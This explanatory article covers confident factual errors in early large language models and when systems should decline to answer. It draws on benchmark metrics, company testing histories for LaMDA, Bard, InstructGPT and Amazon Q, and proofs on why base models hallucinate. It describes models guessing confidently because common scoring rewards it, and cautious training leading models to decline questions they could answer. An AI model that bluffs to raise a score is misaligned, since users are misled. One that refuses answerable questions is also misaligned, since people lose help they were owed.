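# Confident factual errors in early large language models and the choice to let systems decline to answer

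## What counts as a confident error, and what a system can do instead

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Early models often stated false things as confidently as true ones. A reply about a minor historical figure, for example, might give a correct date of birth and an invented date of death in the same assured tone. Company staff and early testers ran into this before the general public did, and developers then had to decide how often a system should answer and how often it should say that it does not know. A system that declines at the slightest doubt usually makes fewer mistakes than one that answers everything, but it also withholds answers that would have been correct.

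Developers usually build an assistant of this kind in three steps. First, the program adjusts its internal settings to get better at predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage in a fitting style. Nobody has marked the statements in that text as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the base model learns only from examples of fluent language. Next, people write example conversations that show how an assistant should reply, and the model trains on those. The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several replies to the same request and further training steers the model towards the sort they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on written demonstrations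 and then on human comparisons to make the InstructGPT models.

### Hallucinations and confident errors

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. OpenAI's page gives this definition and a narrower one that covers only false answers the model states confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also make confidence part of the meaning. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the field has no consensus definition, and most papers report a single error rate that combines confident mistakes with mistakes that came with a warning.

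A confident error is a false answer stated with no sign of doubt, or with more certainty than the system's record justifies. For example, if a system is right only 60% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure, the false answers it gives with that claim are confident errors.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three replies would conclude that the model did not reliably know the date, but an ordinary user asks only once and could mistake any one of these answers for fact.

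Other errors are more stable, and a model may give the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because its training text repeated a common mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers can miss these errors. It also adopts an existing distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with checkable knowledge about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from a document or instruction the user supplied. A summary that adds a claim missing from the original article is unfaithful even if the claim is true. The choice between answering and saying "I don't know" mostly concerns factuality.

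### Five replies to one question

In a made-up example, a user asks what year the public library in the town of Marrowby opened, and the correct answer is 1931. Besides dodging the question or asking for more detail, the system can do five things.

| Outcome | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Plain correct answer | "It opened in 1931." |
| Hedged correct answer | "I think it was 1931, but I'm not certain." |
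| Abstention | "I don't know when it opened." |
| Hedged wrong answer | "Possibly 1928, though I could be mistaken." |
| Confident wrong answer | "It opened in 1928." |

A hedge is an answer that expresses doubt. An abstention gives no answer because the system lacks the knowledge or the confidence. The plain correct reply and the confident wrong one differ only in the year, so a reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell which is correct.

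A confident error need not sound boastful. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge, while only 2.1% used assertive wording. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was still a poor guide to correctness. A user who discarded every hedged answer would lose many correct answers and keep most of the wrong ones. The wording of an answer separated right from wrong with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

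Most tests reduce the five outcomes to three. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), published at OpenAI, describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions whose answers are graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. One sample question asks which Dutch player scored a particular World Cup goal. A reply that names the right man but admits doubt and adds that a teammate may have scored too counts as incorrect, while a reply that tells the user to look it up online counts as not attempted. This grading makes marking easy and the results comparable, but it hides whether a system's mistakes came with a warning. Kalai and colleagues use the same three-way split in their 2026 paper, but they call it deliberately simple and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I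 would guess".

### Declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety

Systems also decline for reasons unrelated to what they know. A model's training text may include plenty of accurate information about explosives, but its developers may still want it to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. Declining because a request is harmful or forbidden is a safety refusal. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early statement of what the company Anthropic wanted from an assistant, lists honesty about the limits of the system's knowledge under "honest" and the polite refusal of dangerous requests under "harmless".

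Later research often uses one word for both. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer and gives three grounds for it: a defect in the question, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values. It also counts expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so the term covers some of what the table above calls hedging.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote matched pairs of requests that illustrate the three grounds for declining to answer. For missing knowledge, they pair a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with one about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. For human values, they pair a request for a tutorial on planning a week's meals with a request for one on picking a front-door lock. For a defective question, they ask when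 the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, then ask again without the year, so the title could refer to more than one film.

Unclear questions are a borderline case, since the best response is often to ask what the user meant. Models often pick one meaning without saying so. In the tests for *Wrong with Confidence*, models stated an assumption or noted what was missing in only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) to questions with missing context.

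Combining all of this into one "refusal rate" would be misleading, because a model that refuses the lock-picking request but invents an author for *Starlight Reverie* would look cautious while making the kind of error at issue here.

### Counting over a hundred questions

Several percentages describe how a system handles questions it might get wrong, and they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. For example, two systems might be given the same 100 factual questions, each with one right answer. System A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B declines to answer 30 and gets 55 right and 15 wrong. Of the 30 that B declines, A gets five right.

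| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate (share of questions answered) | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy (right answers, out of all 100) | 60% | 55% |
| Error rate (wrong answers, out of all 100) | 40% | 15% |
| Accuracy when answering (right answers, out of those given) | 60% | 79% |

A's accuracy is five points higher, but B's error rate is well under half of A's, and users can put more trust in the answers B does give. The whole difference comes from the 30 questions B declined, which lost it five right answers and avoided 25 wrong ones. Whether declining was worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the person who asked, which none of the four percentages measures. Ranking by accuracy favors A regardless of that harm, because abstentions and mistakes both score zero. Kalai and colleagues found that the large majority of influential tests score this way, and OpenAI's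 page compares two of its own models that show the same pattern as A and B.

Papers use different names for these measures. Answer rate is often called "coverage", and accuracy when answering is called "correct given attempted" in the SimpleQA paper and "reliable accuracy" in the survey by Wen and colleagues. The denominator matters when comparing figures, because System B is right on 55% of all questions but 79% of the questions it answers.

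Over-abstention means declining questions that the system would have answered correctly. B did this five times, assuming it would have given the same answers as A. Finding this number requires making the system answer the questions it declined and marking the results. Many studies therefore use a cruder measure, which divides the number of declined questions by the number that a human labeller considers answerable. Wen and colleagues list this measure, and Itai and colleagues use it. It gives B an over-abstention rate of 30%, since every question in the set has an answer, even though 25 of the 30 abstentions spared the user a mistake.

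Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. Askell and colleagues give the example of a system that is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Suppose that System A attached a confidence percentage to each answer. A correctly answered 55 of the 70 questions that B also answered (79%) and five of the 30 that B declined (17%). If A had put 79% on each of the 70 and 17% on each of the 30, it would be perfectly calibrated. It would then behave like B if it declined to answer whenever its confidence fell below 50%, a cut-off called a confidence threshold.

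But good calibration does not guarantee a useful threshold. If A had put 60% on every one of its hundred answers, it would again have been perfectly calibrated, since it got 60 right, but no cut-off could have separated the good answers from the bad. To decline well, a system needs to be more confident on questions it is more likely to get right. If A had claimed 95% on every answer, all 40 of its mistakes would have been confident errors.

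### An older idea

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on letting machines decline to answer back to 1970, before language models. That year, Chow and Hellman each wrote about classifiers that could withhold a verdict, and Chow gave a decision rule for when to do so. These programs usually sorted items into categories, and a rejected case could go to a human expert. A chatbot seldom has an expert available, so when it says "I don't know", the person who asked is left without an answer. Abstaining too often is therefore more of a nuisance in a chatbot than it was in those earlier programs.

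Question-answering research began to address the problem seriously with SQuAD 2.0, the second version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. In the first version, a system answered each question by picking out words from a paragraph that always contained the answer, so a program could do well by choosing whatever looked most related to the question. For the second version, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 further questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection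 Act.

The systems the researchers tested estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when it exceeded a threshold tuned on a separate set of questions. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earned full marks, and any other reply to one earned nothing. The best system scored 66.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for people, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. The same design had scored 85.8 on the first version of the dataset. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the answer planted as bait. Progress was fairly quick, and *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that a later system scored 83.

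That success carries over only partly to chatbots. In SQuAD 2.0, the system is given a paragraph, and a question that the paragraph doesn't answer is unanswerable for every reader. A chatbot working from memory has no paragraph to check, and most of the questions it gets wrong do have answers, which another system or a library could supply. Whether it should decline therefore depends on what that particular model has learned.

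### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on how often a system should decline to answer comes from several kinds of sources, which vary widely in strength. Accounts from inside companies can show who noticed confident errors and when, but they often come from people with a stake in how the events are described. Mathematical arguments can prove that a scoring rule rewards guessing, or that certain errors must follow from certain assumptions, but not how well real training fits those assumptions. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, or ask it for probabilities, to find out whether it has a usable signal of when it doesn't know the answer. Training experiments can show whether developers can use such a signal to change the model's behaviour, and how many good answers they lose by doing so.

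Tests with fixed questions allow comparison between systems, but the questions tend to be short and have one right answer, unlike much of what people ask a chatbot. Experiments on users measure reliance, meaning how far a person adopts a system's answer in their own judgement or decision. These experiments are needed to show whether a hedge helps users. Observing products in use comes closest to the situation people care about, but the results are the hardest to interpret because a company can change the model, its instructions and its search tools in the same week.

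## What company staff and early testers found before and around release

Google had a capable chatbot by 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it almost entirely in-house. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started it as a side project called Meena. Noam Shazeer, from the company's AI research unit, joined later, and the team renamed it LaMDA. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the two men pushed Google to give outside researchers access, build the chatbot into its voice assistant and release a public demo. Executives refused, at least once saying that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in late 2021 to found a startup.

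In December 2022, when ChatGPT was about a week old, Google's staff asked at a company-wide meeting whether they had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI work, replied that giving out wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a startup, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that Dean also said some rivals' models "make stuff up" when unsure of an answer. His reason is plausible because Google's main business depends on people expecting its answers to be right, though executives facing that kind of question also have an interest in presenting a late product as a careful one.

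People who had used tools built on LaMDA told reporters that it sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. The public saw little of this because the demos Google opened in August 2022, in an app called AI Test Kitchen, limited users to a few set scenarios. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president for search, compared such models to a child who thinks an answer is required and so makes up a plausible one. She said Google was training its models to profess ignorance instead, but Fox Business gives no figures for how well that worked.

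### How many of LaMDA's claims had a source

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) gave the model 784 turns of conversation on a variety of topics. Three crowdworkers judged whether each reply made a factual claim about the outside world and, if so, whether a known source supported it. "Groundedness", a measure close to factual accuracy, is the share of replies making such claims that had this support. The largest version of the model scored 57.9% after learning only to predict text, and 73.2% after all its further training.

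A reply such as "I don't know" makes no claim, so it doesn't affect groundedness, and a model could raise its score by saying less. The researchers therefore also reported "informativeness", the share of all replies that made supported claims. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made any claim, and subtracting informativeness from that result gives the share that made an unsupported one.

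| Largest LaMDA model | Groundedness | Replies making a claim | Replies with a supported claim | Replies with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 57.9% | 71% | 41.3% | 30% |
| Plus training for quality and safety | 67.9% | 74% | 50.5% | 24% |
| Plus training to use search | 73.2% | 85% | 62.3% | 23% |

After training, LaMDA made claims more often than before, so its improvement did not come from withholding them. The search tool mainly added supported claims, while the share of replies with unsupported ones hardly changed. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false, since some true statements are hard to source and some sources are wrong.

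The search step helps to explain this. The model drafted a reply, sent queries to tools that included a search engine, and then rewrote the draft using the results. In one example, the draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, which the researchers reject because Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came only in the early 1970s. The search found nothing to support the claim, so the model replaced it with a sourced remark about Gascoigne's practice of Japanese flower arrangement. The system thus responded to a gap in its knowledge by saying something else, which made for livelier conversation than admitting ignorance.

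LaMDA sometimes made factual errors even with access to search. When a user asked when Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, it correctly replied that there was no evidence he ever had, but a few turns later it stated that he had brought back samples of moon rock. In another trial, LaMDA played the role of Mount Everest for educational purposes, and about 30% of its replies contained facts that nobody could trace to a known source.

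Thoppilan and colleagues also tried to avoid noncommittal replies. One of their measures, taken from earlier work on Meena, was whether a reply made sense in context. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on it, higher than some large models. They therefore also scored replies on whether they were specific and interesting, and used those ratings to choose which of several candidate replies the user would see. This is a reasonable way to build a good conversationalist, but it will rarely select a plain "I don't know".

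### Bard and its 80,000 testers

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the LaMDA work, on 6 February 2023. Its promotional video included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, as Prakash (2023) recalls in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*. Elias (2023) reports in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* that the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 9% after the announcement, and that staff called the presentation "rushed" and "botched".

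Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both companies, then asked every employee to spend two to four hours testing Bard, Business Insider reported. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, sent staff a page of dos and don'ts. According to 9to5Google, he told them to rewrite incorrect answers on topics they "understand well" and offered a badge for their internal profiles as a reward. By the time Google opened a public waiting list for Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March, about 80,000 employees had helped test it, by Pichai's count, and Google had invited another 10,000 "trusted testers". Pichai warned staff the same day that things would go wrong.

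*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One tester called Google's chatbot Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a note calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong even on simple factual questions.

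According to people familiar with the matter, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, overruled members of her own team in March after their risk evaluation concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai disputes part of this, saying she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority. The reporting does not specify what kinds of harm the reviewers had in mind, so their evaluation may not have concerned false answers alone.

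The staff remarks are hard to weigh. If all 80,000 employees had given the two hours Pichai asked for, they would have produced 160,000 hours of testing, but only a handful of messages reached the press. "Regularly" might mean three attempts out of four or thirty out of forty, and nobody outside Google can tell which. The 7,000 figure counts people who read one colleague's complaint, not people who found errors. Morale was also low. Google and its parent had just cut about 12,000 jobs, and Maxwell and Langley (2023), in *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs*, reported that staff resented being asked to test Bard at such a time. Some people at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors, but the press was less likely to give such views a headline.

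The complaints were still consistent with the LaMDA measurements from a year earlier, and Google's managers did not really contest the underlying problem. At a company-wide meeting on 2 March, an employee asked why search should be the first big use for models that were good at producing human-sounding text but not at getting facts right. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, answered that "Bard is not search", then conceded that Google could not stop people from using it for search. He said the team would work on conveying the system's confidence to users and would let them view alternative drafts of an answer.

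Google's public remedy was mostly labelling. The employees who spoke to Bloomberg said that leaders had decided in December that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". The label warned people that Bard makes mistakes, but it applied equally to every answer, so someone who asked about diving could not tell from it whether the answer they received was wrong.

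### OpenAI's contractors, friends and family

While developing InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors mark the models' outputs for a list of faults, including hallucination. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the text supplied, such as summaries, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI published these results ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

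These rates measure how often each model was unfaithful to a given text, not how often it would misstate a fact from memory. Contractors could check a summary against the text in front of them, but checking an answer about a minor historical figure would have required outside research. Summarising, extracting and answering from a supplied text made up less than a tenth of the customer requests in one of the project's main training sets, while open questions made up 12.4%. For open questions, the researchers relied on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to them about twice as often as GPT-3.

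OpenAI's announcement of the new models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), reports hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for a model trained only on written demonstrations, and 17.2% for InstructGPT, which was further trained on human comparisons. (The paper gives a slightly higher 21% for InstructGPT, but the order is the same.) Training on comparisons at least doubled the hallucination rate, yet the contractors preferred the resulting outputs. Invented details can make a summary seem fuller, which may partly explain the preference, though these figures cannot settle that.

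The instructions to contractors may also have mattered. During training, OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when their criteria conflicted. For the final evaluation, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, because the researchers said this was what they really cared about.

When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if it was not certain of the correct answer, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 more often gave false ones. This depended on someone writing the instruction, which an ordinary customer might not think to do. OpenAI had offered early versions of the InstructGPT models to customers for more than a year before making them the default in January 2022, when it stated that they still made up facts.

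ChatGPT's trial outside the company was much smaller than Bard's. John Schulman, who led the team that developed ChatGPT, told Kara Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that OpenAI had tried the chat model on perhaps 30 or 40 friends and family, who basically liked it but didn't rave about it. OpenAI's own staff were not very excited either, because they already had the stronger GPT-4. Looking back on ChatGPT's success, Schulman thought it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and "maybe slightly above threshold" in making less up and being somewhat more self-aware.

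Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, made this judgement tentatively and after the product had become a sensation. It is interesting mainly for suggesting that ChatGPT caught on partly because its errors had fallen below a threshold people would tolerate. Testing by forty acquaintances could not have established how rare the errors were, and their lukewarm reaction did not predict the public's.

### Anthropic's early papers on honesty

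Anthropic described what it meant by an honest assistant in December 2021, before it had a product. Askell and colleagues warned that copying the responses of a humble-seeming expert would not be enough. This matters for abstention because a model trained on thousands of human uses of "I'm not sure" can learn when the phrase sounds right, even if its own use of the phrase has no connection to the information it has learned.

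Their own test showed how hard honesty was to measure. The researchers wrote about fifty pairs of replies each for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, and checked whether a model favoured the better reply in each pair. The models did best on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models "certainly do fabricate information" when people question them in open conversation. They also acknowledged a major weakness in the test, which was that it didn't account for what the system knows, although the honesty of a reply depends on it.

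By April 2022 the company was training assistants on human preferences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest of two replies, but largely left them to decide what helpful meant. They did not focus explicitly on honesty because they thought techniques other than pure human feedback might teach it better. A crowdworker can tell which reply is more useful or pleasant, but often doesn't know which is true.

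Training with human feedback improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, and the gain grew with model size. The larger models also beat the versions without this training on every one of seven standard tests except TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Human feedback seems to have helped the models avoid popular misconceptions without making them better at recalling facts.

Both Anthropic papers report experiments rather than staff's everyday experience with the models. The remark about fabrication in open conversation is the closest to a first-hand observation, but it includes no count. There is much less evidence about staff experience from Anthropic than from Google.

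### Galactica and Amazon Q

Meta built Galactica to organise scientific knowledge. *Galactica* (2022) describes training the model on a carefully selected body of scientific text instead of the usual broad collection of web pages. The model did well in tests, scoring 68.2% on one involving equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. Meta put a demo online in November 2022 and took it down within days, after users posted examples of fluent, scholarly-looking nonsense. Carefully selected training text does not stop a model from making things up. The format probably made things worse, because readers are more likely to trust a confident error when it is set out like a journal article.

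A year later, in late November 2023, when the industry already knew about such errors, Amazon announced Q, an assistant for businesses, and opened a free preview. Three days later, Platformer's *Amazon’s Q has ‘severe hallucinations’ and leaks confidential data in public preview* reported internal warnings from employees. One employee had filed the problem as "sev 2", a grade serious enough to page engineers at night and keep them working through the weekend. According to an internal document, Q might give out-of-date security information that could put customers' accounts at risk. Only an expert would catch such an error, since the advice had presumably been correct once.

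Amazon replied that employees were giving feedback through the normal channels, that this had revealed no security issue, and that it would keep tuning the product. After publication it added that Q had not leaked confidential information. In both statements Amazon addressed the alleged leak but did not deny the hallucinations. As Platformer points out, the risks described in the internal document are typical of all large language models, so the warnings do not show that Q was worse than its competitors.

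### What testers could notice

People find errors mainly where they already know the answer, and the companies' instructions reflected this. Google asked its employees for corrections on subjects they understood well, and OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip outputs they lacked the expertise to judge. Both rules are sensible, since a wrong correction would teach the model a new mistake, but they steer attention away from obscure questions, where users are least able to spot a made-up answer. LaMDA's crowdworkers could look things up, which helped. But if three of them all believed they knew a claim to be true, the procedure treated it as common knowledge and nobody checked it, so a misconception they shared would have gone through.

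Paid testers may also be in a hurry. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 choices between pairs of models and found that preference rose steadily with model size, then levelled off between the two largest, although one was four times the size of the other. The researchers did not believe the two were equally capable, and they attributed the result to the simple instructions they had given the workers and the incentive to finish quickly. If raters miss a difference between two models under those conditions, they will probably also miss a fair number of well-worded false statements.

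Rare faults are even harder to find. Thoppilan and colleagues noticed that most of the people they asked to provoke LaMDA into unsafe replies found common problems but not unusual ones. The testers were looking for harmful content, but the same difficulty must apply to factual errors, which can occur on any subject. This is the best argument for a trial on Bard's scale, provided the company keeps count of what people asked as well as what went wrong.

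Unwanted abstentions leave even less trace. The published complaints about Bard and Q concern things the systems said, and employees have more reason to share a made-up restaurant or dangerous diving advice than an "I don't know." The companies were better placed than their testers to look for over-abstention, and OpenAI warned in its launch note for ChatGPT that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

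## The mathematics of guessing and declining

OpenAI's launch note treated over-caution as a fault, while the staff complaints about Bard and Q concerned confident errors. If the harm from each fault is given a number, simple algebra gives the confidence level at which a system should start answering.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and declining scores 0. If the system has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

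p − k(1 − p)

points. This is more than zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k), so the system should answer above that level and decline below it. If a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns, the threshold is 50%. If it costs three times as much, the threshold is 75%. A developer who already has a threshold t in mind can work backwards to the penalty that produces it, which is k = t/(1 − t).

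The rule is essentially the one Chow gave for classifiers in 1970. Chow's rule compares the probability of the most likely category with a cut-off that depends on the penalties for an error and for declining to classify. Kalai and colleagues cite him for the practice of penalizing errors to encourage abstention.

In the earlier hundred-question example, System A answered everything and would score 60 − 40k. System B declined 30 questions and would score 55 − 15k.

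| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Threshold for answering | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 52 | 52 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −80 |

The two systems tie at a penalty of k = 0.2, and B scores higher at any larger penalty. They tie there because A correctly answered five of the 30 questions B declined, or one in six (about 17%), which is the threshold for that penalty. At a penalty of 3, A would have scored higher by declining every question, and at a penalty of 9, B would have too.

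So far "I don't know" has carried no penalty, but in practice the person who asked has wasted some time and may turn to a worse source. If declining loses c points, the system should answer when p is greater than (k − c)/(1 + k), which is a lower threshold. With k = 1 and c = 0.5, for example, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%, and once c is as large as k the system should always answer. The same c would move the tie between A and B from k = 0.2 to k = 0.8. Declining can also do good, for instance by sending a patient to a doctor, in which case c is negative and the threshold rises.

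The values of k and c don't follow from the algebra, and both vary from question to question. Kalai and colleagues note that making up an acronym's meaning is less harmful than making up an elevator's load limit, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake in a student's revision notes.

### Why a base model makes things up

The rule describes what a system should do when unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues try to explain why systems do something else. They start with base models and assume, generously, that every statement in the training text is true. They prove that a base model that fits such text well will still produce falsehoods about some kinds of fact.

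The central idea is that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. A language model gives every possible text a probability, so anyone can use it to classify texts by counting those with a high enough probability as valid. A model that classifies texts poorly in this way must also be poor at writing valid ones.

To make this exact, take a finite collection of plausible texts and divide it into valid ones (V) and errors (E), writing |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is in E. The judge then takes a test that the researchers call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the source of the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Its share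 of wrong verdicts is err_iiv. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The model's error rate is at least twice the judge's, minus two corrections. The first, the ratio |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, as with a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The second, δ (delta), measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model generates any of the texts the judge accepts with how often any of them appears in the source of the training text.

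The proof starts with the case where the judge accepts an error. That error had a probability of 1/(2|E|) of appearing in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up 40% of the source. Only half of the test comes from the source, so this adds 20 points to the judge's error rate. If δ is close to zero, about 40% of the model's output also falls below the cut-off. Very little of that output can be valid, because at most |V| valid texts are below the cut-off and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 40% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the judge's 20 points.

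For example, suppose the model has never seen a certain person's date of birth and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. By the theorem, the model's error rate is then at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

The argument works only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues show why it should be. Next-word training penalizes the model more the less probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model generated its high-probability texts too rarely overall, scaling up their probabilities would lower the penalty, and training pushes towards such improvements. They compare the requirement that δ be small to requiring that a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain match the share of days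 on which it rains. The requirement is weak, since even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability meets it.

### Birthdays mentioned once

A model can't learn birthdays from patterns, as it can spelling, because nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the training data alone. It depends on the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data divided by the number of training examples. If the data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%, and a base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong.

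Facts seen once help estimate how often a model will need facts it has never seen, even though it could have memorized the ones it saw once. Kalai and colleagues start their proof from an estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a naturalist has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them were each the only one recorded of its species, then about a fifth of the birds still to come should belong to species not yet on the list. In the same way, birthdays mentioned once indicate how often the model will have to produce a birthday it never saw, which it can only guess.

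The full statement for birthdays, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and N the number of training examples. With a billion examples and δ at zero, a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of about 19%. With a million examples the floor is below 8%, and with ten thousand it vanishes. The popular version of the result, in which 20% of facts seen once means 20% errors, is therefore a statement about very large training sets. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the floor much.

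Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which left out questions and expressions of ignorance. The newer theorem allows the training text to contain many correct uses of "I don't know", and its lower bound on the error rate still holds. Removing errors from the training text and adding admissions of ignorance would therefore not solve the problem without other changes. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between errors, singletons and calibration.

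The theorem gives a minimum error rate, so it can't predict how many errors a model will make. The names of country capitals appear often in training text, which makes the minimum zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

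Other errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model can't tell whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If both are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3. The same company's R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. More training text on the same subjects would not have fixed either fault.

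### A system that never errs

These theorems don't make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala pointed out that the rough version of the result cannot be true as stated, because a model could always say "I don't know" and never state a falsehood.

The δ term resolves the contradiction. Suppose the source of the training text nearly always gives a date when a birthday comes up. The program always outputs "I don't know", which almost never appears in the source, so δ is close to 1. Subtracting δ brings the floor below zero, so the theorem no longer rules out any error rate.

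Kalai and colleagues also describe a slightly more useful system that never errs. It has a list of questions with checked answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums like 3 + 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Removing these errors requires moving the model away from imitating its source, which later training can do.

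The 2026 version therefore predicts that a well-behaved assistant will be poorly calibrated, in the sense of having a large δ. This quantity does not measure whether a system that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. An assistant that says "I don't know" far more often than people do in its training text will have a large δ, but its confidence in the answers it does give may still be accurate.

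### Avoiding falsehood and keeping breadth

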